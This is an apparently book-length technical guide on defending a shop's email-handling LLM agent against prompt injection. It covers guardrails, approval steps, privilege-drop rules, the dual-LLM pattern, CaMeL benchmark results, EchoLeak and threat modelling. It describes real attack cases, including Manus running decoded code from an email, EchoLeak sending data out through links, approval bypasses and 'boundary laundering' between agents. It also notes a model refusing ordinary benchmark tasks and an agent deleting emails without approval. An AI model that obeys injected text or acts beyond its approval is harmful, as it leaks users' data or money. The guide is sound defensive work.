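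The Agents SDK also has tool guardrails, which check a call before it runs. They cover functions that the developer defines, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for running commands, editing files and operating a computer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

Each of these settings has a legitimate use:

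| Setting | Useful for | Unsafe when |
|---|---|---|
| Annotate only | Measuring false alarms before blocking anyone | No other code acts on the annotation before the tool runs |
| Asynchronous filter | Showing text to a reader quickly | A few words can do the damage, or software acts on the text as it arrives |
| Parallel input check | Faster replies from an agent that can only talk | The agent can pay, send or delete something before the verdict |
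| Errors count as safe | Keeping a chatbot available while a check is down | The check guards an action that nobody can undo |

Developers can also turn a blocking check into one that only logs. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, a violation stops execution by default, but developers can suppress the error and handle the violation themselves. They might do this to show customers a polite message, but if their code then lets the call continue, the check no longer blocks anything.

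### The Manus case

Manus, a commercial AI agent that people connect to their email and other accounts, gave its owner a late warning in tests by the security research group Salt Labs. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* reports that the researchers sent a hidden instruction to an inbox that Manus could read. Manus started to follow the instruction, but a security mechanism detected the danger and interrupted the agent.

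The researchers then sent a short, harmless piece of test code in a disguised form. Manus decoded it, ran it on a server, and notified the owner afterwards. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says nobody can exploit it any longer.

The warning means some part of the system recognised the attack, but only after the code had run. It is unclear from TechRadar's account why the detection came late. If the detector ran too late, making Manus wait for its result would have been enough. If the detector could recognise the code only once decoded, Manus would have needed another check between decoding and running it. Forbidding the agent to run any code that arrives by email is a simpler remedy for both problems, and most people who want help with an inbox would lose little.

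Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* described an earlier case in which an injection could get Manus to open part of its machine to the public internet without anyone confirming it.

### Building a denial mechanism

The shop already has an enforcement point that every tool call must pass, so the classifier's verdict belongs there. For each call, the software does the following:

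1. It applies the permission policy. This check is exact and quick, and a request for $400 does not need a classifier.
2. It looks up how much damage the tool could do, using a table that the shop's developer wrote and the model cannot change.
3. It sends the classifier the exact call and the email that led to it, then waits for the verdict.
4. If the classifier fails, takes too long or returns an answer that the software does not recognise, the software records the verdict as "unknown" and never as "safe".
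5. It uses the verdict and the possible damage to select one of four outcomes.
6. It carries out that outcome and records the call, the verdict and the result.

The developer has to define the four outcomes precisely:

- Allow: the software runs the call once, with the arguments that the classifier checked.
- Refuse: the software does not run the call. The model receives a fixed message and can continue with the rest of its work.
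- Quarantine: the software refuses the call, ends the run and sets the email aside so that no later run includes it.
- Hold for approval: the software stores the call without running it and asks a person to decide. If nobody approves the call within a day, the software refuses it.

The Agents SDK provides most of this. Its tool guardrails can allow a call, reject it with a message, or stop the run with an error, and a separate feature holds calls for approval. The developer would have to write the quarantine, which is useful because the attacker's text stays in the model's input after a plain refusal and may lead to a different call. A plain refusal is better for an honest customer whose email triggered a false alarm, since the agent can explain the problem and carry on.

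Failing closed means a refund waits when the classifier is unavailable. OpenAI recommends failing closed for agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, and tells developers to refuse an action if its review times out. The shop does not need to fail closed everywhere. An agent can look up Maria's order during an outage without doing damage, provided the order is hers and any reply still has to pass the check.

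### Testing that a flagged call does not run

A developer can test the denial mechanism without knowing how accurate the classifier is. The test replaces the classifier with a stub, a few lines of code that always return the same answer, and replaces the payment service with a fake one that counts payments. The developer then submits a valid $40 refund. If the shop has decided to hold flagged refunds, the counts should be:

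| What the stub returns | Payments expected |
|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 0 |
| An error | 0 |
| Nothing within the time limit | 0 |
| An empty or garbled answer | 0 |
| "Safe" | 1 |

The last row is necessary because a refund tool that never worked would pass all the other tests. The developer should repeat the test for every route to the payment service, including scheduled jobs and other agents.

Even short examples can contain errors that this test would catch. One in OpenAI's *Guardrails* is meant to stop an agent from doing maths homework, but its condition is reversed, so the check triggers on questions that are not about homework and lets homework through. Even if the classifier were always right, the code would do the opposite of what the developer wanted. The equivalent example in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* has the correct condition.

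The test counts payments because a log of decisions can be misleading. Singh and Srinivasa studied an agent that ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment, with no network access. A separate program outside the sandbox delivered the agent's approved requests. When an injected instruction added a secret to a request for an approved service, the program delivered the secret too, even though the sandbox was still blocking the agent's network access. The researchers found this by checking what the service received and which files had changed, independently of the controls' logs.

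### Does blocking break the product?

Product teams often have good reasons to prefer a check that flags problems without blocking them. False alarms from a blocking check turn away honest customers, and every check the agent waits for slows it down.

Ning and colleagues measured how severe the disruption can be. They gave two models the saved records of 200 agent runs and asked them to decide, at each step, whether to block the next action. Some attacks did their damage in the task that loaded the poisoned skill, while others first altered the skill and did their damage in a later task.

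| Model deciding | Type of attack | Successful attacks missed | Other runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Immediate | 4% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Delayed | 12% | 40% |
| Sonnet 5 | Immediate | 36% | 26% |
| Sonnet 5 | Delayed | 44% | 14% |

GPT-5.6 Terra stopped most of the attacks but would have made many agents unusable. Sonnet 5 interrupted less work but missed more than a third of the attacks. The "other runs" were those in which the attack failed, so many may have involved a poisoned skill, and some of the blocks may have been justified. The sample is also small. If it contained 50 runs of each type, which would fit the percentages, a 4% miss rate is two missed attacks, and the true miss rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%.

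Checking every step causes part of the disruption. If a run has 20 steps and each has an independent 2.7% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.973^20, or about 42%. If only two of the steps can cause damage and the software checks only those, the chance falls to about 5%. In practice, false alarms are not independent, and they may be more common on the consequential steps, but limiting the checks would still prevent many of them.

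Waiting for the classifier's verdict doesn't have to add much delay either. The classifier can check the email while the model processes it, as long as the software waits for the verdict before making the first consequential call. If the classifier finishes before the model is ready to make that call, the customer waits no longer than before.

Some disruption comes from rules that are cruder than necessary. In Singh and Srinivasa's strictest configuration, the sandbox had no network access and no program to deliver requests. They observed no harm from attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another because it could not upload anything. In a later test, a rule that accepted only one exact text blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because they were formatted differently. Once the software ignored formatting differences,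 it accepted the legitimate uploads and still blocked the attacks. These tests used one model and a few runs, so they show only that such a fix is possible.

### Matching the response to the damage

The shop can decide how to treat a flagged call by comparing what each response would cost. Let q be the probability that a flagged call is an attack, and H the damage that remains after the shop has reversed whatever it can. Holding a call costs c in staff time and delay, and a reviewer stops a share s of the attacks that the software holds. Refusing an honest customer costs d. The average cost per flagged call is then:

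- Allow and record: q × H
- Hold for approval: c + q × (1 − s) × H
- Refuse: (1 − q) × d

The best of the three responses is the one with the smallest loss. H depends on whether the action can be undone, so it is close to zero for a label on a support ticket and large for a leaked address.

Suppose c is $2, d is $10, and 10 of the shop's 100,000 emails are attacks. If a classifier catches nine of them, q is 0.9% with a false positive rate of 1%, and about 15% with a rate of 0.05%. The table shows which response is cheapest for different amounts of damage.

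| False positive rate | Attacks stopped by the reviewer | Allow and record | Hold | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | Under $250 | $250 to $8,900 | Over $8,900 |
| 1% | 50% | Under $450 | $450 to $1,800 | Over $1,800 |
| 0.05% | 90% | Under $15 | $15 to $420 | Over $420 |
| 0.05% | 50% | Under $26 | $26 to $85 | Over $85 |

With the worse classifier, the shop should not hold any flagged refunds, because the policy already limits each refund to $100 and the false alarms would cost more than the fraud. With the better classifier and an attentive reviewer, it should hold every flagged refund over $15. With either classifier, a reply that could disclose many customers' records calls for a stronger response than a refund does.

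The dollar amounts are invented, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones. The probability q also changes when attackers learn the rule. If the shop lets flagged refunds of $14 through, attackers will ask for $14 more often, a larger share of the flagged calls will be attacks, and the shop should lower the limit. Daily caps on refunds restrict the loss until the shop has updated its estimate of q.

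A possible set of responses for the shop, with the better classifier, is:

| Requested action | If flagged | If the classifier is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the sender's own order | Allow and record | Allow and record |
| Refund $15 or less | Allow and record, within the daily cap | Try again, then hold |
| Refund $15.01 to $100 | Hold | Try again, then hold |
| Send a reply with no personal data | Hold | Wait until it is available |
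| Send a reply with personal data | Refuse and quarantine the email | Refuse |

### Human approval and approval fatigue

An approval step only works if code enforces it. OpenAI says that when a model in its Agents SDK requests a tool that needs approval, the software records the request without running the tool and returns the paused run to the application. The application approves or rejects the request and resumes the same run, possibly much later. The example code approves every request automatically, so a developer who copied it unchanged would have no person reviewing the requests.

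When approval is only an instruction in the prompt, a person can watch the damage happen without being able to prevent it. Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait for her approval, and she saw it deleting her emails but could not stop it from her phone. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had to run to her computer and shut down the agent's processes. The instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. If the email service had required a separate confirmation for each deletion, losing the instruction would have done no harm.

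The reviewer also needs accurate information. OpenAI advises showing the reviewer the exact action the agent proposes and only the context needed to judge it. The shop's reviewer should see the order number, the amount and the customer's original email. A summary by the model would be less reliable, because the email that deceived the model could also have influenced the summary. In Leong's experiment, agents often said or implied that a folder was safe after deleting its parent folder.

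A refund that someone approves the next morning should go through the refund policy again, since the shop may have refunded the same order in the meantime. The approval code needs its own security tests. Trail of Bits, a security company, bypassed the human approval step for running system commands in three agent platforms.

Even a well-built approval step depends on the reviewer's attention. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests without examining them after a long series of harmless ones. The classifier with a 1% false positive rate produces about 112 alerts for every attack it catches. A reviewer who approved everything would be right 99% of the time and would rarely find out about the attacks they had approved. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, about one alert in seven is an attack, so the reviewer has more reason to read each one.

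OpenAI's guide gives no estimate of how often reviewers approve requests they should reject, so the shop should measure it. A manager can occasionally use a test account to add a fake attack to the queue and record whether the reviewer rejects it. The share rejected is an estimate of s. If that share falls from 90% to 50%, the shop with the better classifier should hold flagged calls only when the possible damage is below about $85, down from about $420, and refuse the rest.

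## Limiting what a deceived model can do

The classifier will miss some attacks and reviewers will approve others, so the shop's agent will sometimes follow instructions in an attacker's email. The shop can tolerate this if the agent can do little harm by obeying. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. This principle also covers the agent's output, since a reply can carry private data in a link or contain an instruction that another model reads later.

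To limit what a deceived model can do, permission checks have to depend on what the model has read as well as on who is asking. Suppose an employee who may read every customer's orders asks the agent to summarise the morning's complaints, and one complaint contains an injected instruction to look up another customer's orders. An enforcement point that checks only the employee's rights will allow the lookup.

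### Three simple rules

David C recommends that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. The rule came out of an exchange on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection. While Maria's email is in the input, the agent may do only what Maria could do on the shop's website, such as view her orders or ask for a refund. An agent summarising complaints for an employee would lose access to other customers' orders as soon as it opened the first complaint.

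The rule covers one party at a time. The cautious extension to several is to keep only the actions that all of them may take:

P(run) = P(agent) ∩ P(party 1) ∩ … ∩ P(party n)

Each P is a set of permitted actions. If the input contains emails from both Maria and another customer, Tom, the agent is not allowed to look up either customer's orders, because neither customer is allowed to see the other's. The shop should therefore handle each email in a separate run.

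Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, instead proposed checking whether an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can steal data from an agent that has all three. The third is easy to overlook because an agent without an email tool can still send data out by loading an image or showing the user a link whose web address contains the stolen text. Willison's examples include a GitHub MCP server that supplied all three on its own, by letting an agent read private code, read issues filed by strangers and publish changes.

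Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third part to cover other kinds of damage. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes state or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through a person's approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an assistant that manages someone's inbox. It could follow the rule by reading only emails from trusted senders (B and C), working without access to private data (A and C), or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (A and B).

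The three rules give different answers for several designs the shop might consider:

| Design | Privilege drop | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a customer's email, looks up that customer's orders, replies only to that customer | Allowed | All three parts present, but the data reaches only its owner | Needs supervision |
| Reads a customer's email and pays refunds, without seeing records or sending replies | Forbidden, unless customers may refund themselves | Allowed | Needs supervision |
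| Reads customers' emails and everyone's orders, and shows staff a report without links or images | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Reads only text written by staff, then changes orders and emails customers | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The first design is close to what the shop wants, and the privilege-drop rule is the best way to judge it, since Maria gains nothing by tricking the agent into telling her about her own order. The Rule of Two requires supervision even for this harmless reply, because it counts capabilities regardless of whose data is involved. The second design passes Willison's test only because that test covers theft of data, and a fraudulent refund is theft of money. Under the Rule of Two, the shop's refund policy could arguably serve as the "reliable check", since it runs in code and limits each payment.

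Two of the rules allow the third design because no data can leave it. But one customer's email could still distort what staff read in the report about another customer, and the privilege-drop rule prevents that.

The privilege-drop rule suits the shop because each email has one sender with an account. It is less useful for an agent that reads web pages, whose authors have no privileges in the company's systems. Meta's rule lets such an agent do more. For example, the agent can search the web first, then permanently give up the ability to communicate and gain access to internal systems.

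Code has to apply whichever rule the shop chooses. The software can remove tools from a run when an email enters the input and keep them removed until the run ends. It must also treat anything the model writes after reading the email as if the sender had written it. Otherwise the model could copy an injected line into a saved note, and a later run that still has all its tools could read it.

### Six design patterns

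An agent that loses its tools whenever it reads an email is safe but may be unable to do its job. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to arrange an application so that it can still do useful work:

| Pattern | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Cause the wrong choice from the list, if it is in the request itself |
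| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside text | Change the contents of a call, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no, for a later step to combine | Falsify the answer for its own document |
| Dual LLM | One model has tools but never sees outside text, and a second model reads the text but has no tools | Falsify what the second model extracts |
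| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and passes outside text to models without tools | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's text once the model has turned it into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

The researchers doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can offer reliable security guarantees. They argue that an agent built for one application can, because its developer knows which actions it needs. They support this with ten case studies, in which they reason about possible designs but do not measure attack rates. They also expect most applications to need more than one pattern.

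The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, suits the shop's mailbox. The software gives Maria's email to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must fill in a form:

```
order_number:  whole number
request:       refund | return | delivery question | other
reason:        damaged | wrong item | never arrived | none
amount:        number, or empty
```

Ordinary code rejects any output that does not fit the form. A second model, or a simple program, then receives the form and the order record, but not the email, and decides what to do. The form has no field for the line about penguins, so that line is not passed on.

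An attacker who completely controls the quarantined model can only choose values for four fields. Any customer could do the same by filling in a refund form on the shop's website, and shops have long known how to process such forms safely. This protection depends on leaving out free text. In one of their medical case studies, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a model's written summary of a patient's message can still carry an injection, unlike a structured list of symptoms.

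The reply to Maria can follow the context-minimisation pattern. The model that writes it receives only the form, the order record and the refund outcome, so an injected link or insult never reaches it. For the same reason, it cannot respond to Maria's remark that the kettle was a birthday present.

Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) describes the same approach under the name type-directed privilege separation and lists its drawbacks. A developer has to design the form for each application, the agent sometimes performs worse because the form omits useful context, and an attacker can still waste the quarantined model's time and tokens.

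### How CaMeL runs a request

A fixed form works when the developer knows in advance what people will ask for, but an assistant for employees receives requests that nobody anticipated. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, has a model write a new program for each request. It combines the dual LLM pattern with labels on every piece of data.

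Suppose an employee writes: "Send the invoice for order 1047 to the address Maria gives in her latest email." In CaMeL, the program might look like this:

```
email   = latest_email(from = "Maria")
address = quarantined_model("Which address should get the invoice?", email)
invoice = get_invoice(order = 1047)
send_email(to = address, attachment = invoice)
```

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the parts of the system. Applied to this request, they work as follows:

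1. A privileged model receives the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes the program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the first line and stores Maria's email as a variable. It attaches a label that records where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The interpreter passes the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools, and stores the address it returns. The address inherits the email's label.
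4. The interpreter fetches the invoice. Its label lists Maria and the shop's staff as permitted readers.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels. This policy refuses the call unless the recipient is one of the invoice's permitted readers.

A value that the program computes from x and y should carry the history of both, so its label combines theirs:

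sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The program and the labels stop different attacks. If Maria's email contains an injected request to forward the customer list, the request has no effect, because the program has no step that forwards the list and the email cannot add one. If the injection instead makes the quarantined model return an attacker's address, the program runs as written and tries to send the invoice there, and only the policy stops it.

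The policy would also block a genuine request from Maria to send the invoice to her accountant. The labels don't show whether a recipient is an accountant or a thief, so the employee would have to approve the new recipient.

CaMeL applies its policies only when a tool is about to run, so a plan may do a lot of work before it fails. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check on the whole program before it starts. This check can also enforce rules about order, such as requiring confirmation before a drastic action. Because it has to simplify loops, it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

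### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared CaMeL with nine other defences on AgentDojo, using the benchmark's standard attack and an adaptive one. In the adaptive attack, a language model revised each injection over six rounds, using only feedback on whether it had worked. Across five models, CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of them.

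Rewording an attack helps little against CaMeL, because its labels depend on where a text came from, not how it is worded. By contrast, on GPT-4o-mini, the success rate of attacks against the PIGuard classifier rose from 0% with the standard text to 28.0% with adaptive text. But the protection from labels also depends on correctly written policies.

The most recent test, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), uses newer models and divides AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents, with an orchestrator that delegates work to them. It includes 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked ones for each model and configuration. The table shows the results without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with multi-CaMeL, the paper's version for groups of agents.

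| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, no CaMeL | Tasks completed, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks completed, multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
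| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The researchers used no data policies, so these rates measure the effect of fixing the program in advance, not how well the labels protect against altered data.

CaMeL's reduction in task completion has shrunk with better models. With CaMeL in each agent, GPT-4.1's completion rate fell by 40 percentage points and GPT-5.5's fell by 13. Fable 5's figures are hard to interpret because it refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark as a security test. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a second benchmark, on industrial maintenance, GPT-5.5 lost 5 points and Fable 5 lost 21, so a capable model can still have a large drop.

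CaMeL's measured benefit has also fallen. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any help, so on this benchmark CaMeL lowered its score by 13 points without preventing any attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 may not be immune, because stronger adaptive attacks might succeed, as some did against its predecessor GPT-5.4 in tests by Jain and colleagues. Whether CaMeL is worth using with a new model therefore depends on attacks outside AgentDojo and on how much harm a single successful attack could do.

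In the *ToolFence* (2026) comparison, CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, because its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls.

### When one agent instructs another

The few attacks that got past CaMeL in separate agents all worked the same way. The orchestrator correctly treated a web page as untrusted and never showed it to its own privileged model. But it then inserted text from the page into a request to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole request as its user's instruction, so its privileged model read the injection and wrote it into the program.

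Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that it is possible in any such hierarchy where some tool returns untrusted text, if an agent can pass one tool's result to another. Protecting each agent separately is therefore not enough. If the shop's support agent forwarded Maria's email to a refund agent as part of an instruction, the refund agent would follow the email as if it were the support agent's own instruction.

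In Multi-CaMeL, each request contains an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter forbids the instruction from depending on any tool's output. The receiving agent can use the variables, but its privileged model cannot read them. The researchers describe the further loss as generally modest, but it was 13 points on GPT-4.1 and 16 on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Garby and colleagues showed in 2026 that CaMeL's interpreter can also miss indirect dependencies, a gap that multi-CaMeL inherits. Suppose a program sets the recipient to "warehouse" and changes it to "manager" if the quarantined model finds that an email is urgent. If the email is not urgent, the recipient stays "warehouse" and can keep its trusted label, even though the email's content determined the recipient.

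### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails, files and chats. The flaw, which they named EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), let an outsider make Copilot disclose internal data by sending one email to an employee.

Microsoft rated the flaw critical, with a severity of 9.3 out of 10, and fixed it before disclosing it in June 2025. Customers did not have to do anything, and The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence that criminals had used it.

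Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack evaded Microsoft's classifier for injected prompts and a filter that removes links from answers. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025), it also got around the content security policy, a list of the sites that a web page may contact.

The attack sent the data out as part of a web address. Willison (2025) described this as a link that sends the data when someone clicks it, while The Hacker News and Positive Technologies state that the attack needed no action by the user. Willison counts image loading as a way to send data out because software that automatically loads an image contacts the image's address without a click.

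Ordinary permissions did not stop the attack because each step was normal on its own. Copilot is supposed to read incoming email, the employee was allowed to open the internal files, and answers often contain links. Positive Technologies attributes the flaw to a lack of isolation between trust boundaries, the points where data passes between parties with different levels of trust. Nothing prevented an outsider's text from influencing what Copilot did with internal data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* quotes the finders as saying that an "underprivileged email" should have no connection to privileged data.

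Restricting the data at either of two points should have prevented the leak. Under the privilege-drop rule, Copilot would have lost access to internal files once it read the outsider's email. This would also have blocked much of what people want from Copilot, such as answering a client's question from the company's own documents. Labels would allow that work and stop the data later. An address containing text from an internal file would carry a label that lets only employees read it, so the software would refuse to use it to contact an outside server.

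A cruder rule might also have stopped the attack. For its example travel assistant, Meta suggests opening only web addresses from trusted sources, and none that the agent has constructed. These conclusions are based on how the attack worked, not on tests of the vulnerable version.

### Tasks whose next step depends on the text

CaMeL and the plan-then-execute pattern both require the model to decide what to do before it reads the outside text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this limits an email assistant little, because untrusted data should rarely determine which actions it takes. But in later experiments, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks came from fixing the program before seeing any data. In some of these tasks, the need for another step became clear only after a tool returned its result. An ordinary agent can add that step, but a CaMeL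 agent can take it only if its program already allows for it.

These tasks are also the most dangerous for an ordinary agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content. When the user left the action open, as in a request to do everything on a web page's to-do list, the standard attack on an undefended GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% on the two more precise kinds of task.

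For many of the open tasks, Progent and DRIFT, another system that restricts tool calls, permitted only tools that read data. This kept attack success low, but an agent that can only read data cannot complete a to-do list that involves sending or paying.

The shop's agent has this problem with every email, because its only trusted instruction is to handle whatever arrives. With the form, the developer can avoid this by writing one program in advance with a branch for each kind of request: check a refund against the policy, send a return label, look up a delivery, or pass the email to a person. An email's contents can still determine which branch runs, which Peters-Gill and colleagues call branch steering, so each branch has to be safe for any sender.

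The drawback is that employees have to answer the emails that fit no branch. If 5% of the shop's 100,000 emails were in the "other" category, they would have to answer 5,000. They could use those emails to decide which branch to add next.

### The work of labelling data

CaMeL also needs an exact description of the structure of each tool's results, because its privileged model writes code to process a result before receiving one. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions to every tool in both benchmarks. They consider this a modest, one-time task for a given set of tools, but most of the MCP tools in the survey cited by Millstone and colleagues lacked such descriptions.

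Deciding who may read each piece of data takes more judgement. A label that is too strict blocks useful work, as with Maria's accountant, and one that is too loose lets data leak. Labels can also become wrong without anyone changing them. Red Hat warns that attackers may find a way to manipulate an input that was once trustworthy. For example, if the shop adds customer reviews to its product pages, a label marking those pages as staff-written is no longer correct.

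### False content in permitted actions

None of these designs prevents an attacker from lying. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends the user's schedule to their boss. An injection in a calendar entry cannot change the recipient or add another action, but it can rewrite the schedule, so the boss receives false information from an address they trust. Labels do not block the message either, because the boss is allowed to read it.

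*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to track what influences an agent, concludes that harm can come from a text's influence as well as its content. Labels can at least make that influence visible. The shop could show staff which parts of a report come from customers' emails, so a claim such as "the manager has already approved this" appears next to its writer's name.

Meta says its rule does not cover false statements in an agent's answers or mistakes the agent makes when no attacker is involved. When a design needs all three of Meta's properties, the usual remedy is human approval, which brings back approval fatigue.

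For the shop, the remaining harm is small enough to list. The table covers the case where the shop uses the form, the refund policy and a reply tool that can write only to the sender's verified address, and where an attacker completely controls what the quarantined model writes.

| What the attacker attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| A refund for a kettle that arrived intact | Succeeds, up to $100 at a time and $200 a day for each account |
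| Reading another customer's order | Fails, because the lookup covers only the sender's orders |
| Sending data to another address | Fails, because the reply tool has no field for a recipient |
| Leaving instructions for a later run | Fails, because the form has no free text |
| Wasting employees' time | Succeeds, by marking emails as "other" |

These results hold only for the tools the agent has now. Suppose a developer gave the quarantined model a web search tool to identify products. Instructions injected through an email could then make the model include a customer's details in its search terms, and the data would leave the shop before anyone saw the form.

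## Why threat models of LLM applications go out of date

Adding the web search tool would take a few lines of code. Even if those lines had no bugs, they would invalidate the team's conclusion that the quarantined model has no way to send data out. A threat model records such conclusions and the facts behind them, and in an LLM application those facts can change while the code that relies on them stays the same.

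### What a threat model contains

Most threat modelling methods follow four questions popularised by the security engineer Adam Shostack: What are we working on? What can go wrong? What are we going to do about it? Did we do a good job?

To answer the question of what they are working on, a team draws a data-flow diagram. It shows the people, programs and stores of data, with an arrow for each flow between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries that the flows cross. Written as a list, with `||` for a trust boundary, the shop's diagram includes these flows:

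```
customer           -- email -->        ||  model's input
model              -- tool call -->    ||  enforcement point
enforcement point  -- lookup -->           order database
order database     -- order record --> ||  model's input
enforcement point  -- refund -->       ||  payment service
enforcement point  -- reply -->        ||  customer
```

Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* places a new component in an existing trust zone if someone who gained access to another component in that zone would also gain access to the new one. By that test, the shop's model belongs in the same zone as the emails it reads, because whoever controls an email may control the model's output. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* treats the code that assembles the prompt as a security boundary because it combines text from several sources.

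To find what can go wrong, the team goes through the boundaries with a checklist. The best known is STRIDE, which two Microsoft engineers devised in 1999 and named after six kinds of threat:

| Threat | Example at the shop's mailbox |
|---|---|
| Spoofing: posing as someone else | A stranger puts Maria's address in the "from" line |
| Tampering: altering data or code | An email changes a saved note that later runs will read |
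| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | A customer denies asking for a refund, and the log does not link it to an email |
| Information disclosure | A reply contains another customer's address |
| Denial of service | Thousands of long emails use up the month's budget for the model |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining powers one should not have | An email gets the agent to change an order the sender does not own |

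The team then chooses a control for each threat, or records why it accepts the risk, and tests whether the controls work. Every control also depends on assumptions, which are the part of the document most likely to become false. The shop might record these:

| Assumption | What depends on it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Only staff write the help pages | The agent reads them without screening | The shop adds a forum where customers answer each other |
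| The parcel company's tool returns only a delivery status | Its results go straight into the model's input | The company adds a free-text note from the driver |
| The model follows fewer than 1 in 200 injected instructions | Staff have time to correct the resulting mistakes | The provider changes the model, or attackers find better wording |

The shop's team would cause the first failure, a supplier the second, and either a supplier or an attacker the third. Only the forum would necessarily involve changing the shop's own software.

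### What MAESTRO and MITRE ATLAS add

STRIDE examines a system one boundary at a time, which suits software whose code determines which boundaries a request crosses. Leath and Huang (2026) point out in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* that in an agent, the model decides which boundaries to cross while it runs. After a single message, the agent might read a file, query a database and send the result to an outside address, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

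Huang's MAESTRO framework divides such systems into seven layers: the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. A team looks for threats within each layer and for attacks that pass from one layer to another. In the shop, for example, an email with injected instructions would influence the model, which would pick a tool that changes an order record.

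Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into TITO, a program that scans an application's code, and ran it on a sample agent with five tools. The scan found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. A conventional scanner would also have caught the most serious threat, an exposed password for the model provider's service. TITO also traced a path from a user's message, through the model, to tools that ran without any permission check. The agent saved its conversations, so one injection could affect later sessions.

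This shows what a layered analysis can find, but Leath and Huang are promoting their own tool and did not compare it with a careful human review. They also say that every agent with tool access has critical findings. If so, a critical finding does little to distinguish a good design from a bad one. The scanner reads code and mainly covers the lowest three layers, so it would miss changes a supplier makes on its own servers.

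MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, grouped by the attacker's goal, such as gaining access or stealing data. Using STRIDE, the shop's team would ask whether an email could elevate its sender's privileges. ATLAS lists a specific way to do this, indirect prompt injection. MITRE adds techniques as they become known, so a checklist copied from ATLAS at launch will lack any added later.

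### How three small releases open a path

Suppose the shop had built its agent in three releases and written the threat model before the first one. The first release was a chat window on the website that answered questions using the public help pages. It had no access to private data, and only the visitor who typed a message saw the reply. The team reasonably concluded that the worst outcome was an embarrassing answer.

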